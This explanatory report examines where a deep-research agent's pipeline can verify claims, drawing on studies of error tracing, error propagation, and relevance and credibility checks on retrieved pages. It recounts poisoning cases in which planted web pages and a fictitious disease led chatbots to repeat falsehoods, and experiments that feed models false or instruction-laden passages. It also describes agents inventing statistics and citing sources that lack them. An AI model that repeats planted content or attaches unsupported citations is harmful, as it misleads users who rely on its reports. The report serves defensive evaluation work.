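# Where in an agent's pipeline claims should be verified

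## What an agent's claims are and what checking them means

A research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that answers a question by searching for documents, taking notes on them and writing a report with citations. Companies often sell such programs under the name "deep research". Any statement in the report may be wrong, because a web page was wrong, because the model misread the page, or because the model made something up. Verification means testing those statements. A developer can have the agent's pipeline do this when a document arrives, while the agent is reasoning, before it acts through a tool, or once the answer is finished. Each point offers different evidence to test against and a different chance to repair the error.

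Suppose a doctor asks an agent how many people a painkiller trial enrolled and whether the trial met its goal. This invented trial randomly assigned 240 people, 118 to the drug and 122 to a placebo, and 213 of them stayed to the end. Its primary outcome, the measure the investigators had named in advance as the goal, was pain after 24 hours. The drug did no better than the placebo on that measure. The drug group did sleep longer, but sleep was a secondary outcome. The correct answer is that the trial enrolled 240 people and did not meet its goal.

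### From question to answer

The simplest way to give a language model evidence is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches once and puts the documents it finds into the model's input, and the model then answers. A research agent searches many times and decides what to look for next. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. A finer division makes it easier to see where claims could be checked.

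| Stage | What it passes on | In the trial example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The user's request | Enrolment and result of the trial |
| Plan | Sub-questions, usually in order | Find the registry entry, then the journal article |
| Search | Queries, then a list of links with short extracts | Ten links for the drug's name |
| Documents | The text of the chosen pages | Registry entry, article, a news story |
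| Notes | Extracts or summaries, with their sources | "240 randomised (registry)" |
| Reasoning | Conclusions from the notes | "Pain did not improve, so the trial missed its goal" |
| Tool calls | Requests to other programs, and the results | A calculator adds 118 and 122 |
| Answer | A report with citations | "The trial enrolled 240 people and missed its goal" |

Real agents loop through the middle rows. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines this loop formally. At step *t* the agent has a working memory *M<sub>t</sub>*, which starts out holding only the user's question. The model chooses to retrieve, reason, use a tool, or stop. If it retrieves a text *o<sub>t</sub>*, the new memory is *M<sub>t+1</sub>* = *M<sub>t</sub>* ∪ {*o<sub>t</sub>*}. If it reasons its way to a conclusion *c<sub>t</sub>*, the conclusion is added the same way. When the model stops, it generates the answer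 from the memory. A quotation from the registry and a guess by the model therefore enter the memory with the same status, and later steps can build on either unless the developer adds a check.

Many agents also split the work among several models, each of which receives only what another passes on. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source systems with this design. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In one system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator receives the notes, the plan and a list of page titles and addresses, but not the pages. In another, MS-Agent, the model that summarises a page receives only its first 50,000 characters. These hand-overs limit what a late check can find. If the orchestrator receives the note "213 people enrolled" but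 the page said 240, it cannot detect the error unless it is also given the page.

### Claims, support and truth

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, whether it comes from a document, a note, a reasoning step or an answer. "The trial enrolled 240 people and missed its goal" contains two claims, and one can be false while the other is true. How finely to split text into claims is partly a matter of taste. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that the splitting has no natural end. For example, a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York can be split into one claim for each state, and these can be split further into claims as basic as "California exists".

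Checking a claim can mean testing whether the evidence supports it or whether it is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s." Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test. They assumed that the source was a fit reference and left its quality to other checks.

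The terminology is unsettled. Support is also called "faithfulness" or "attribution", and truth is also called "factuality" or "correctness". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, where the output departs from the text the model received, from factuality errors, where it departs from real-world facts. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer business questions, scores the two separately because an answer can be faithful but incorrect, or can contain the correct value along with unsupported additions.

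A claim can be fully supported by its source and still be false. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with a made-up claim about his own prowess. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the claim. An answer that repeats it and links to the page is fully supported, and comparing the answer with the page would not reveal that the claim is false.

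Asking for a second source is of limited help. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted blog posts and preprints about "bixonimania", an eye condition she had invented. She describes in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* how chatbots came to suggest it as a diagnosis. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition, so anyone looking for confirmation in a journal could find it.

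### Four errors in the trial example

The agent asked about the painkiller trial can go wrong in four ways, and they differ in what they do to support and truth.

A *false page* is a source that is itself wrong, as in the hot-dog case. If a news story transposes the digits and gives 420 participants, and the agent copies the number and cites the story, the claim is supported but false. Medical sources disagree often enough for this to be a practical worry. Vuković and Pranić (2025), in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared the public registry entries of 258 trials with the published articles. The two matched on study size in 90.3% of trials and on primary outcomes in 77.5%. Omissions counted as mismatches, and a mismatch does not show which source is wrong. An older paper, *Differences in Reporting of Analyses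 in Internal Company Documents*, found that a company's internal report and the publication disagreed on the number randomised in three of ten trials, in one case by 42 to 25. One of the three publications was a conference abstract with preliminary results. The researchers found no reason for the other two disagreements.

In a *misreading*, the agent misreports a page that is correct. The article says that 240 people were randomised and 213 completed the trial, and the agent writes down that 213 enrolled. That claim is false, and the page does not support it. This mistake is easy to make with trial abstracts. Of the 1,020 abstracts in *Beyond human gold standards*, 22 gave no sample size, and others gave only the size of each group. When the group sizes had to be added up, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for individual human reviewers but only 3 to 6 for the language models. Results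 seem to be harder to extract than background facts such as enrolment. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, extracted 81.6% of background items without error, but only 64.4% of outcomes.

An agent can draw an *unsound conclusion*, one that its notes don't support, even when the notes are accurate. Suppose a trial tested whether a drug reduces pain, and it didn't. The agent correctly records that patients on the drug slept longer, then concludes that the trial met its goal. That conclusion is false, but it would be unsound even if pain had improved, because the note about sleep is no reason to believe it.

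In a *wrong citation*, the agent correctly reports 240 but links to an article about a different trial of the same drug, so the cited page does not support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues traced a case of this in AI-Q. A note gave figures for pension funds' infrastructure investments but cited only an OECD report that did not contain them. The researcher model had found the figures in other documents. The orchestrator then included both the figures and the citation in the final report.

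A flawless check of support would catch the last three but miss 420. A check of truth would catch 420, but on its own it would miss the bad citation.

### The parts of a check

A check has the same parts wherever it sits in the pipeline. A verifier (program code, the agent's own model or another model) compares a claim with evidence and issues a verdict, which then has to lead to some action.

Extracting a claim can introduce errors before checking begins, because a sentence can lose its meaning outside its paragraph. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", it may look false to a verifier that finds him opposing regulation of something else. In the trial example, "the drug did not reduce pain" omits "after 24 hours", so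 a study that measured pain after two hours could seem to refute it. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context does harm only if restoring it would change the verdict. This standard is more practical than asking whether the claim reads well on its own.

The evidence a verifier uses largely determines whether it checks support or truth. If it sees only the cited page, it checks whether that page supports the claim, and 420 passes. If it runs a new search, it may find the registry entry with 240. The check then begins to bear on truth, but the verifier has to decide which source to believe. A verifier with too little evidence can also reject a correct answer. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, built a small question-answering agent with separate verifiers, and on average it retrieved only 67% of the paragraphs its questions required. They saw no correct answer rejected for this reason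 in their pilot, but a verifier that sees only what the agent retrieved could well reject one.

A verdict of "unsupported" can mean that the evidence contradicts the claim or that it does not settle the matter. The agent can revise a claim that the evidence contradicts, but another search makes more sense when the evidence does not settle the matter. The agent can also drop the claim or abstain, which means telling the user that it could not establish the answer. Afoud and Wu want ordinary program code to enforce the verdict, so that the agent cannot treat it as advice and carry on. They also cap the number of retries, after which the agent abstains and names the stage that failed.

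### How a verifier compares claim and evidence

The comparison tests whether a text entails a claim, which means that the claim must be true whenever the text is. Logicians write this as D ⊨ s, for a document D and a sentence s. For example, "240 participants were randomised" entails that the trial had more than 200 participants, but not that 240 people finished it.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes sentences that a document supports explicitly from those it supports implicitly, where D ⊨ s holds but the reader has to make an inference. It calls a sentence fabricated if the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not help either. Between these are sentences that follow from the document only when it is combined with outside knowledge E. For example, if the article reports the difference in pain with a p-value of 0.11 and no comment, "The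 trial missed its goal" follows only for a reader who knows that investigators usually require a value below 0.05. Developers have to decide whether a support check should accept such sentences, and two verifiers that apply different rules will disagree about some claims even when neither has made an error.

One tool for this check is a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates how likely it is that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The other is a general language model prompted to do the check. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) is typical. The model receives a document and one sentence from a summary, and is told to output 1 if the document directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 if it doesn't or if the model is unsure.

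Metropolitansky and Larson compared the two tools on 80 claims, checking whether each claim followed from the sentence it came from. GPT-4o's answers, given a purpose-written prompt, differed from their labels on five claims. A 2020 NLI model's answers differed on 32 in one set-up and 12 in another. The sample is small, and the same people wrote the prompt and the labels, but the gap is wide. It is also easier to check whether a claim follows from a single sentence in its context than whether it follows from a long web page.

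A rule-based check uses program code instead of a model to test something exact, such as whether a quotation occurs in its source or whether the number 240 appears on the cited page. It takes very little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses any error that its rule does not describe. The misread enrolment figure passes, for example, because "213" does appear in the article. Afoud and Wu describe a run in which the agent had to identify an Italian navigator who explored for England. It picked the wrong man, and from him went on to James Cook. Both results passed every rule because each was of the right type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. In another case, a model caught an error that seven rules had missed, an unfilled placeholder where the answer should have been. Afoud and Wu then wrote a rule for that error in three lines of code.

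The two kinds of check combine well. Hirsch and colleagues have a model pick out the passages that support a sentence, use a plain text match to confirm that those passages occur in the input, and then ask a model whether the passages together entail the sentence. The text match catches invented quotations, and the entailment test catches real quotations that don't support the sentence.

### Misses and false rejections

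A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong claim (a miss) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The miss rate is the share of wrong claims it accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct claims it rejects.

Suppose an agent produces 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The verifier accepts 5 of the 20 wrong claims, a miss rate of 25%, and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, a false-rejection rate of 10%. If the agent drops every rejected claim, 77 remain and 5 of them are wrong, so the share of wrong claims falls from 20% to about 6.5%, but 8 correct claims are lost. A verifier that accepted everything would be 80% accurate without catching a single error, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a verifier.

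With a better agent, the same two rates make a larger share of refusals mistaken. If only 4 of the agent's 100 claims are wrong, the verifier catches 3 of them but also refuses about 10 correct ones, so roughly three in four refusals are mistakes. An instruction such as "when in doubt, refuse" reduces misses but adds more false rejections.

Both rates also depend on what counts as wrong. A verifier that accepts the figure of 420 has missed an error if its task is to judge truth, but not if its task is to judge support. Even when the task is only to judge support, the human labels used as the standard are uncertain. Hirsch and colleagues had people sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "insufficient citations", and their automatic checker chose the same category in 76% of cases. The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another, and a third person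 had to settle their disputes.

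## Where false claims arise and which of them reach the final answer

A false claim in a research report may have started with the model that wrote the report, or that model may have copied it from a note that was already wrong. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the start or the end of a run deserves more attention, largely because they count different things as errors and look for causes in different ways. Hirsch and colleagues traced most errors in finished reports to the model that writes them. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues found that in two commercial agents, most of the errors that caused further errors came in the first third of the run.

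### Tracing an error to its source

Hirsch and colleagues test each component of a system (searcher, researcher, orchestrator) against the text it received. They assume that this text is correct and properly cited, so they charge a component only with the errors it adds. Each sentence goes through a series of tests, and the first failure settles the type of error:

1. If the supporting passages in the component's input do not together entail the sentence, it is a hallucination.
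2. The program sets aside passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer entail the sentence, the component relied on uncited material.
3. If the sentence itself has no citation, that is the error.
4. If it has citations, the program keeps only the passages whose sources the sentence also cites. If these do not entail the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

In the last test, the program keeps a passage σ only if its citations, *C<sub>σ</sub>*, are all among the sentence's citations, *C<sub>s</sub>* (*C<sub>σ</sub>* ⊆ *C<sub>s</sub>*). It therefore drops a passage with two sources when the sentence cites only one of them.

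Hirsch and colleagues trace errors by starting with sentences in the final report that lack a needed citation or that their cited pages do not support. They check whether the orchestrator's inputs support each sentence. If not, the orchestrator introduced the error and the trace stops. If so, the supporting passages show which component to test next. They continue until they find a mistake or reach a web page.

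Suppose the report on the painkiller trial gives the misread enrolment figure, 213 instead of 240, and links to the journal article. The orchestrator had only a note that gave 213 and cited the article, and it copied the figure and the source correctly. The next step to check is therefore the researcher, which wrote the note from the text of the article. That text does not support the note, so the error began with the researcher.

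AI-Q produced a longer chain of this kind in a report on the US Space Force. A search summary described a new office for coordinating work in the region between the Earth and the Moon, and added that the office would feed tracking data into joint databases. The claim about tracking data was not in any of the pages behind the summary. The researcher repeated it in a note with links to those pages, which were real articles, and the orchestrator carried the claim and the links into the report. The researcher and the orchestrator both passed their own tests.

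Errors can also become harder to recognise on the way to the final answer. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling the size of a computing cluster, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed this to a vague remark about "scheduled bounds on node pools". A checker could look up the commands and find them missing, but the remark contains much less that can be checked.

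The trace runs backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it catches the latest mistake in a chain and can miss earlier ones. If a researcher makes up a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the trace attributes the error to the orchestrator. A false alarm at the orchestrator also ends the trace. Both effects raise the share of errors attributed to the orchestrator.

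The method may raise false alarms, because it matched the human labels only 76% of the time. Its agreement with those labels on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two human annotators. The method also has to pick the right supporting passages, because these determine where the trace goes next. It agreed with the annotators on 75% of the relevant sentences. All the sentences in this comparison came from AI-Q, so the method's accuracy on other systems is unknown.

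### Results for three research systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and a third open-source system, TrajectoryKit. They ran each system on 20 research questions and sampled up to ten sentences from each component per question. In the table, a "mistake" is any failure of the tests above, including a missing citation.

| System | Component | Mistakes in its own output | Share of final-report errors that began there |
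|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Extracts from single pages | 3.8% | none |
| AI-Q | Search summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Extracts from single pages | 6.4% | none |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of single pages | 0.9% | none |
| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | 46.6% | none |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
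| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of single pages | 14.9% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's notes | 50.0% | none |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Components that handle one page at a time make few mistakes, but errors are much more likely when a component combines several pages. AI-Q's researcher gets most of its sentences wrong but accounts for only 14.8% of the errors in the final reports, partly because much of what it writes never reaches the report. Every sentence in the report also passes through the orchestrator, which can introduce errors into a correct note, and any sentence that both components got wrong is attributed to the orchestrator in the trace.

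Most of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q concern citations, but it was also the main source of unsupported content. About 31% of all the errors in the final reports were hallucinations. From the published counts, that is roughly 73 hallucinations, and the orchestrator produced about 60 of them. Lost links therefore explain only part of its large share of the errors.

A hallucination in this sense can be true. In one report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food, but its notes did not support part of the description. The cited paper did discuss some of the unsupported points, which the model had probably learned about in training.

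The other two systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, fail differently. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Almost all the errors made by MS-Agent's orchestrator were citation errors. Some of its citations gave only the number of an internal note, which is useless to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in the final report were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that does not contain it.

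Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model explains this better than the design does. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, whereas the other two systems give the orchestrator a much stronger model than they give the components below it. Hirsch and colleagues did not test this by swapping the models, so it remains a guess. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, saw a similar contrast between two other research systems, which also ran on different models. In 100 runs of each, the first system put unsupported content in its report 25 times and the second 80 times, while the first strayed from the question 51 times and the second 7 times. AI-Q's pattern may not hold for another system, so a developer would have to trace that system's own errors.

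### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues used the results to change AI-Q in two ways, and tested each change separately on 50 questions. The first change gave the orchestrator extracts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. The second kept the notes but added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt not to use information without citations.

The unmodified system had a citation recall of 64.5% on these questions and a citation precision (the share of citations that help to support their sentence) of 87.6%. With page extracts, recall was 69.7% and precision 94.1%. With the extra instruction, recall was 69.6% and precision 91.0%. The quality score of the reports barely changed. These are good results for such small changes, but the standard errors of the recall figures are 3 to 4 percentage points, so part of the gain in recall could be chance.

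The instruction mainly fixed the errors it mentioned. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but hallucinations made up a larger share of those that remained. Because the orchestrator made fewer mistakes, the researcher's share of the final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. This rise doesn't mean that the researcher got worse.

### What happens to errors in notes

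Giving the orchestrator page extracts works around a general weakness of summaries, which is that a summary written from an earlier one can't recover what the earlier one lost. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this in 56 small text-based game worlds with hidden rules. Eight agents took turns, each playing one round and then leaving the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, based on that round and the note it had received. Because Liu knew the rules, each note could be graded fact by fact.

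Notes tended to preserve whatever was in them, right or wrong. With the two strongest models, a correct fact carried over into the next note in 89% and 87% of cases. The next note repeated a wrong fact in 60% and 49% of cases and corrected it in only 16% and 20%. Wrong facts made up only 6% and 4% of all facts in the later notes, but omissions did more damage, and a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about one time in seven.

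A single agent that remembered all eight rounds did better than the chain. Liu also let each writer read the full record of earlier rounds before writing a note of the same length. In the worlds where the chain had lost the most, this recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models. Telling the writer to record which rules it had verified, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, helped little. These are artificial games, and a research agent can often reopen a page, but the result agrees with the AI-Q repair. Both updates to an agent's notes and checks on those notes should work from the original documents.

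### Errors that set off other errors

Zhan and colleagues looked at whole runs, including the plans and interim summaries that a reader of the final report never sees. They broke each run into single claims and planned actions and sorted the errors into four types:

- In a grounding error, the retrieved documents do not support a claim, or the cited document does not support it although another one does.
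- In a noise-induced error, the agent has found relevant evidence but neglects it.
- In an intent error, the plan misreads the question or ignores one of its conditions.
- In a propagation error, the agent plans an action that builds on an earlier hallucination.

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents, from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and an open-source agent from Salesforce. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 deliberately hard questions. They picked 75 because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and altered the other 25 to make them unanswerable. Error rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

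The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims and attached the wrong source to another 7% to 21%. Propagation errors were far less common. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination, in the five agents whose plans were visible. (Grok's interface did not show them.)

That low figure seems to conflict with claims that errors cascade. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) reports that, for three models on 40 tasks, when one step failed, the next step also failed in 91% to 100% of cases. Much of the gap arises because the benchmark considers only steps that follow a failure, while Zhan and colleagues divide by all planned actions, most of which follow no relevant error. A hard task can also make two steps in a row fail without the first causing the second.

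The finding about early errors comes from a separate analysis of the Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce agents, the only ones that showed enough of their intermediate work. Zhan and colleagues graphed each run, drawing an arrow from an earlier error to a later one if the earlier claim entailed the later claim or a planned action built on it. When they divided each run into thirds, more than 57% of the errors that started an arrow in Gemini and OpenAI came in the first third. Salesforce's agent had fewer of these early errors, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third. This hardly changed when they replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 questions, so the timing may depend more on how the system is built than on the model.

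The 57% figure measures when the source errors happened, not how many errors led to others or how much harm they did. We should expect the share to exceed one third anyway, because an early error leaves more of the run for later errors to follow from it. An arrow between two errors also doesn't prove that the first caused the second, and Zhan and colleagues call the links potential dependencies. If an agent twice wrongly claims that 213 people enrolled, it may have copied its first mistake or misread the same page again.

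Early mistakes might last because the agents relied heavily on documents they had retrieved early and used much less of what they found later, even when the later documents were more relevant. Such an agent is less likely to notice when a later page contradicts what it read first.

### Why the studies point to different places

The tracing method identifies which component last damaged a sentence in the report, while the graph shows which earlier errors a later error might depend on. An early mistake can therefore be very important in the graph without appearing in the trace.

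*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find a snooker match that met a long list of conditions and report the total points. The agent settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking the conditions. One condition was the year the losing player turned professional, and the agent satisfied it with the winner's year. From then on it searched for facts about the wrong match. Most of the automatic auditors that examined the run flagged that the agent had confused the winner with the loser, but not that it had chosen the match too early.

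An agent in this position could still write a report in which every sentence about the match is true and well cited. Hirsch and colleagues would have no false claim to trace, because the cited pages would support the sentences. The same would happen if the agent in the painkiller example picked the wrong trial of the same drug at the start and then reported that trial's enrolment accurately.

Wang and colleagues had experts mark the errors in 2,790 runs, and their results are compatible with both studies. In the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the first error tended to come either very early or very late. The experts found errors in only 2.9% of the passages where the agent was searching, compared with 60.5% of those where it chose between candidates or committed to an answer, and 51.8% of those where it wrote the final answer. They also marked passages that relied on an earlier error,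 so the last two rates include some errors that began earlier in the run.

The end of the run is a good place to detect unsupported sentences. Hirsch and colleagues traced only errors they had already found by comparing the final report with its cited pages. That comparison works wherever the error began, as long as the verifier gets the original pages and not just the notes. The origin matters more for the repair, because the orchestrator can restore a citation it dropped, but if the note was wrong, someone has to go back to the page.

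Early checks are most useful for claims that guide the rest of the search, such as which match or which trial the question is about. If such a claim is wrong, correcting the final answer's wording won't help, because the agent has collected the wrong evidence. Checking every claim early would be wasteful, because some errors don't stop the agent from reaching the right answer. In Wang and colleagues' data, 36.9% of the runs that reached the right answer contained at least one error.

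It would help to know which early errors decide the outcome. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would turn a wrong final answer into a right one. This definition is closer to causation than entailment between two claims is. In practice, human annotators judged which step was responsible, and they initially agreed in 77.9% of cases.

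Models are much worse at finding this step. When Liu and colleagues showed 13 models from 2025 or earlier the complete log of a run, the best model identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong runs, compared with 8.7% for guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. The test is harder than everyday diagnosis because the researchers had removed the runs on which four models agreed. When GPT-5 instead judged each step as it came, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used about 3.4 times as many tokens. This is some evidence for checking during the run, when the verifier has to judge only the latest step rather than search a long log for the error.

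### False pages count as correct

Hirsch and colleagues stop tracing at the web page, and Zhan and colleagues compare claims with the retrieved documents, so neither group counts it as an error when an agent faithfully reports a false page. The news story's figure of 420 participants, for example, would pass all their tests. The 84.7% and the 57% therefore describe only errors that the agents themselves add. They don't measure how many false claims come in from the web, which researchers can do by planting false documents among the search results. Liu and colleagues would count 420 as an error, but only because they start from questions whose answers they already know.

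## Checking documents as they are retrieved

Researchers measure the harm from false pages by giving a model a fixed set of documents and varying how many are false. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, three passages per question and had a program alter facts in some of them. On questions that the model answered correctly with the original passages, 36% of its answers were wrong when one passage was false, 54% when two were and 72% when all three were. When the program found nothing to alter, 0.4% were wrong. These figures are rough because the test had only 37 different questions, and the 95% confidence interval for three false passages runs from 52% to 92%.

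Many of the spoiled answers were refusals. With three false passages, the model declined to give a definite answer in 63% of runs and repeated a planted falsehood in 15%. Its instructions were to answer only from the passages, and it followed them strictly. When Fasolino supplied three true passages on an unrelated topic, the model refused all 147 times, although it got 84% right with no passages.

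A stronger model with freer instructions also got questions wrong that it could answer from memory. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) told GPT-4o to choose the most reliable information if its passages conflicted. GPT-4o had correctly answered 74 of 100 questions about common misconceptions from memory. It got 57% of those 74 wrong when given three false passages, and 38% wrong when given three ordinary Wikipedia passages. A program had picked the Wikipedia passages by matching words, and Yigit-Sert suspects that some were incomplete or irrelevant. Filtering out false passages would therefore prevent only some of the errors.

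A document check tests a page before the agent relies on it. There are five main kinds.

| Check | Input | What the verifier does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance grading | The question and a page | Scores how well they match | Pages to keep, or a new search |
| Credibility scoring | A page or a single fact from it | Estimates how far it deserves trust | A score that removes the page or reduces its influence |
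| Comparison with trusted knowledge | A page and a reference | Looks for conflicts between them | A choice between the two, or a warning |
| Comparison between pages | All the retrieved pages | Looks for contradictions and outliers | The pages that agree, or a warning |
| Isolated answering | The question with one page at a time | Answers from each page, then combines the answers | One answer |

### Grading relevance

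*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) describes an early example of relevance grading, called Corrective RAG. A small language model scores each page's relevance to the question from −1 to 1. In the original settings, if any page scores above 0.59, the system keeps the best-matching extracts. If every page scores below −0.99, it discards all the pages and searches the web. Otherwise, it uses both the extracts and a web search. The names of these outcomes, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "Ambiguous", are confusing because the grader judges only relevance.

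Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system from free components. On 1,385 questions about obscure people, places and works, the rebuilt system answered 54.4% correctly and plain RAG 51.4%. Plain RAG received only the top page, so the rebuilt system's small gain may come partly from having more text. A version that also searched Wikipedia when the grader's result was uncertain answered 53.2% correctly. Yalavarthi ran each version once, so these differences could be due to chance.

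The grader seems to match names more than meaning. Yalavarthi estimated how much each word contributed to the score in nine examples, and names usually mattered most. For the question "Who directed Titanic?", the grader gave a low score to a page with the right answer, perhaps because its training questions included few film titles. It also did poorly when applied to school science questions, which rarely contain a person's name, and put 88.3% of them in the "Ambiguous" group.

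A page can score high without containing the answer. On 40 questions about people's religion, the grader most often rated the pages a good match, but the system answered only 5% correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to pages that were on the right topic but did not include the person's religion.

A relevant page can still be false. In the painkiller example, the news story that gives 420 participants instead of 240 names the right drug and the right trial, so a relevance grader would keep it. Relevance grading helps filter out the unhelpful passages that may have kept GPT-4o from answering so many questions correctly, but it offers little protection against false pages on the right subject.

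### Scoring credibility

A credibility score can come from the source's standing, such as how often other pages link to it, or from a model that reads the text. The system can then drop low-scoring pages, show the scores to the model that writes the answer, or reduce that model's attention to low-scoring pages.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, score single facts instead of whole pages. A model first breaks each page into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "the trial – enrolled – 240 people". Another model considers whether the subject and object are real and whether the relation between them is correct, and gives the triple a credibility score η. The system also calculates Φ, the similarity between the triple and the question together with any facts it has already chosen. The two combine into a reliability score:

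*R* = αΦ + (1 − α)η

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between relevance and credibility. A model builds a chain of facts from the highest-scoring triples, one step at a time, and stops when the chain is enough to answer the question.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on three sets of 1,000 questions that typically need two to four facts from different pages. Each question came with 10 or 20 Wikipedia pages, to which they added one false page written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with Llama 3 8B. "Ideal" scores identify the false material correctly. For ReliableRAG, the table shows the variant that did better when the scores came from a model.

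| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, no false page | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Plain RAG, one false page | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Dropping low-scoring pages, model's scores | 38.6 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG, model's scores | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| ReliableRAG, ideal scores | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |

One false page removed more than half of the correct answers on HotpotQA. Dropping low-scoring pages recovered most of that loss, and ReliableRAG's more elaborate procedure added less than two points. The procedure helped more on the other two datasets, where it even beat plain RAG given no false page. Breaking pages into facts and chaining them probably helps with such questions whether or not any page is false.

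The largest differences are between the last two rows. With ideal scores, ReliableRAG gained a further 10 to 16 points, so the quality of the scores limits the method more than the way it uses them does. The scoring model relies only on its own knowledge. It can recognise that Albert Einstein was not the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, an example from Jiang and colleagues, but it cannot tell whether an obscure trial enrolled 240 people or 420.

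In the main comparison, ReliableRAG always received a false page, so the results don't show how many correct answers it would lose if no page were false, which is the usual situation for most agents.

### Comparing pages with trusted knowledge

A verifier can compare a retrieved page with a reference, such as the model's own memory, instead of judging how plausible the page is. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), AstuteRAG first has the model generate information relevant to the question from memory. It then groups this information with the retrieved pages, separates what agrees from what conflicts, and answers from whichever version it rates more reliable.

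Checking retrieved pages against the model's memory can protect an answer that the model already knows. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested AstuteRAG with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. When the top-ranked page contained malicious instructions to the model, AstuteRAG answered 58% correctly and plain RAG 31%. But on clean pages, AstuteRAG scored 59% and plain RAG 67%. The loss was greater on questions about current news, where accuracy on clean pages fell from 77% to 60%. A model's memory is a poor reference for events after its training. The result also depends on the model, since the small Llama 3.2 3B lost no accuracy on the clean news questions.

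The reference can also be an outside database. For the painkiller trial, a program could look up the trial in the public registry and flag any page that gives a different enrolment figure. This would expose the false news story, but it would also raise false alarms, because registry and article did not match on study size in about a tenth of the trials that Vuković and Pranić compared. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check the article again, though a weak one for discarding it.

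### Comparing pages with one another

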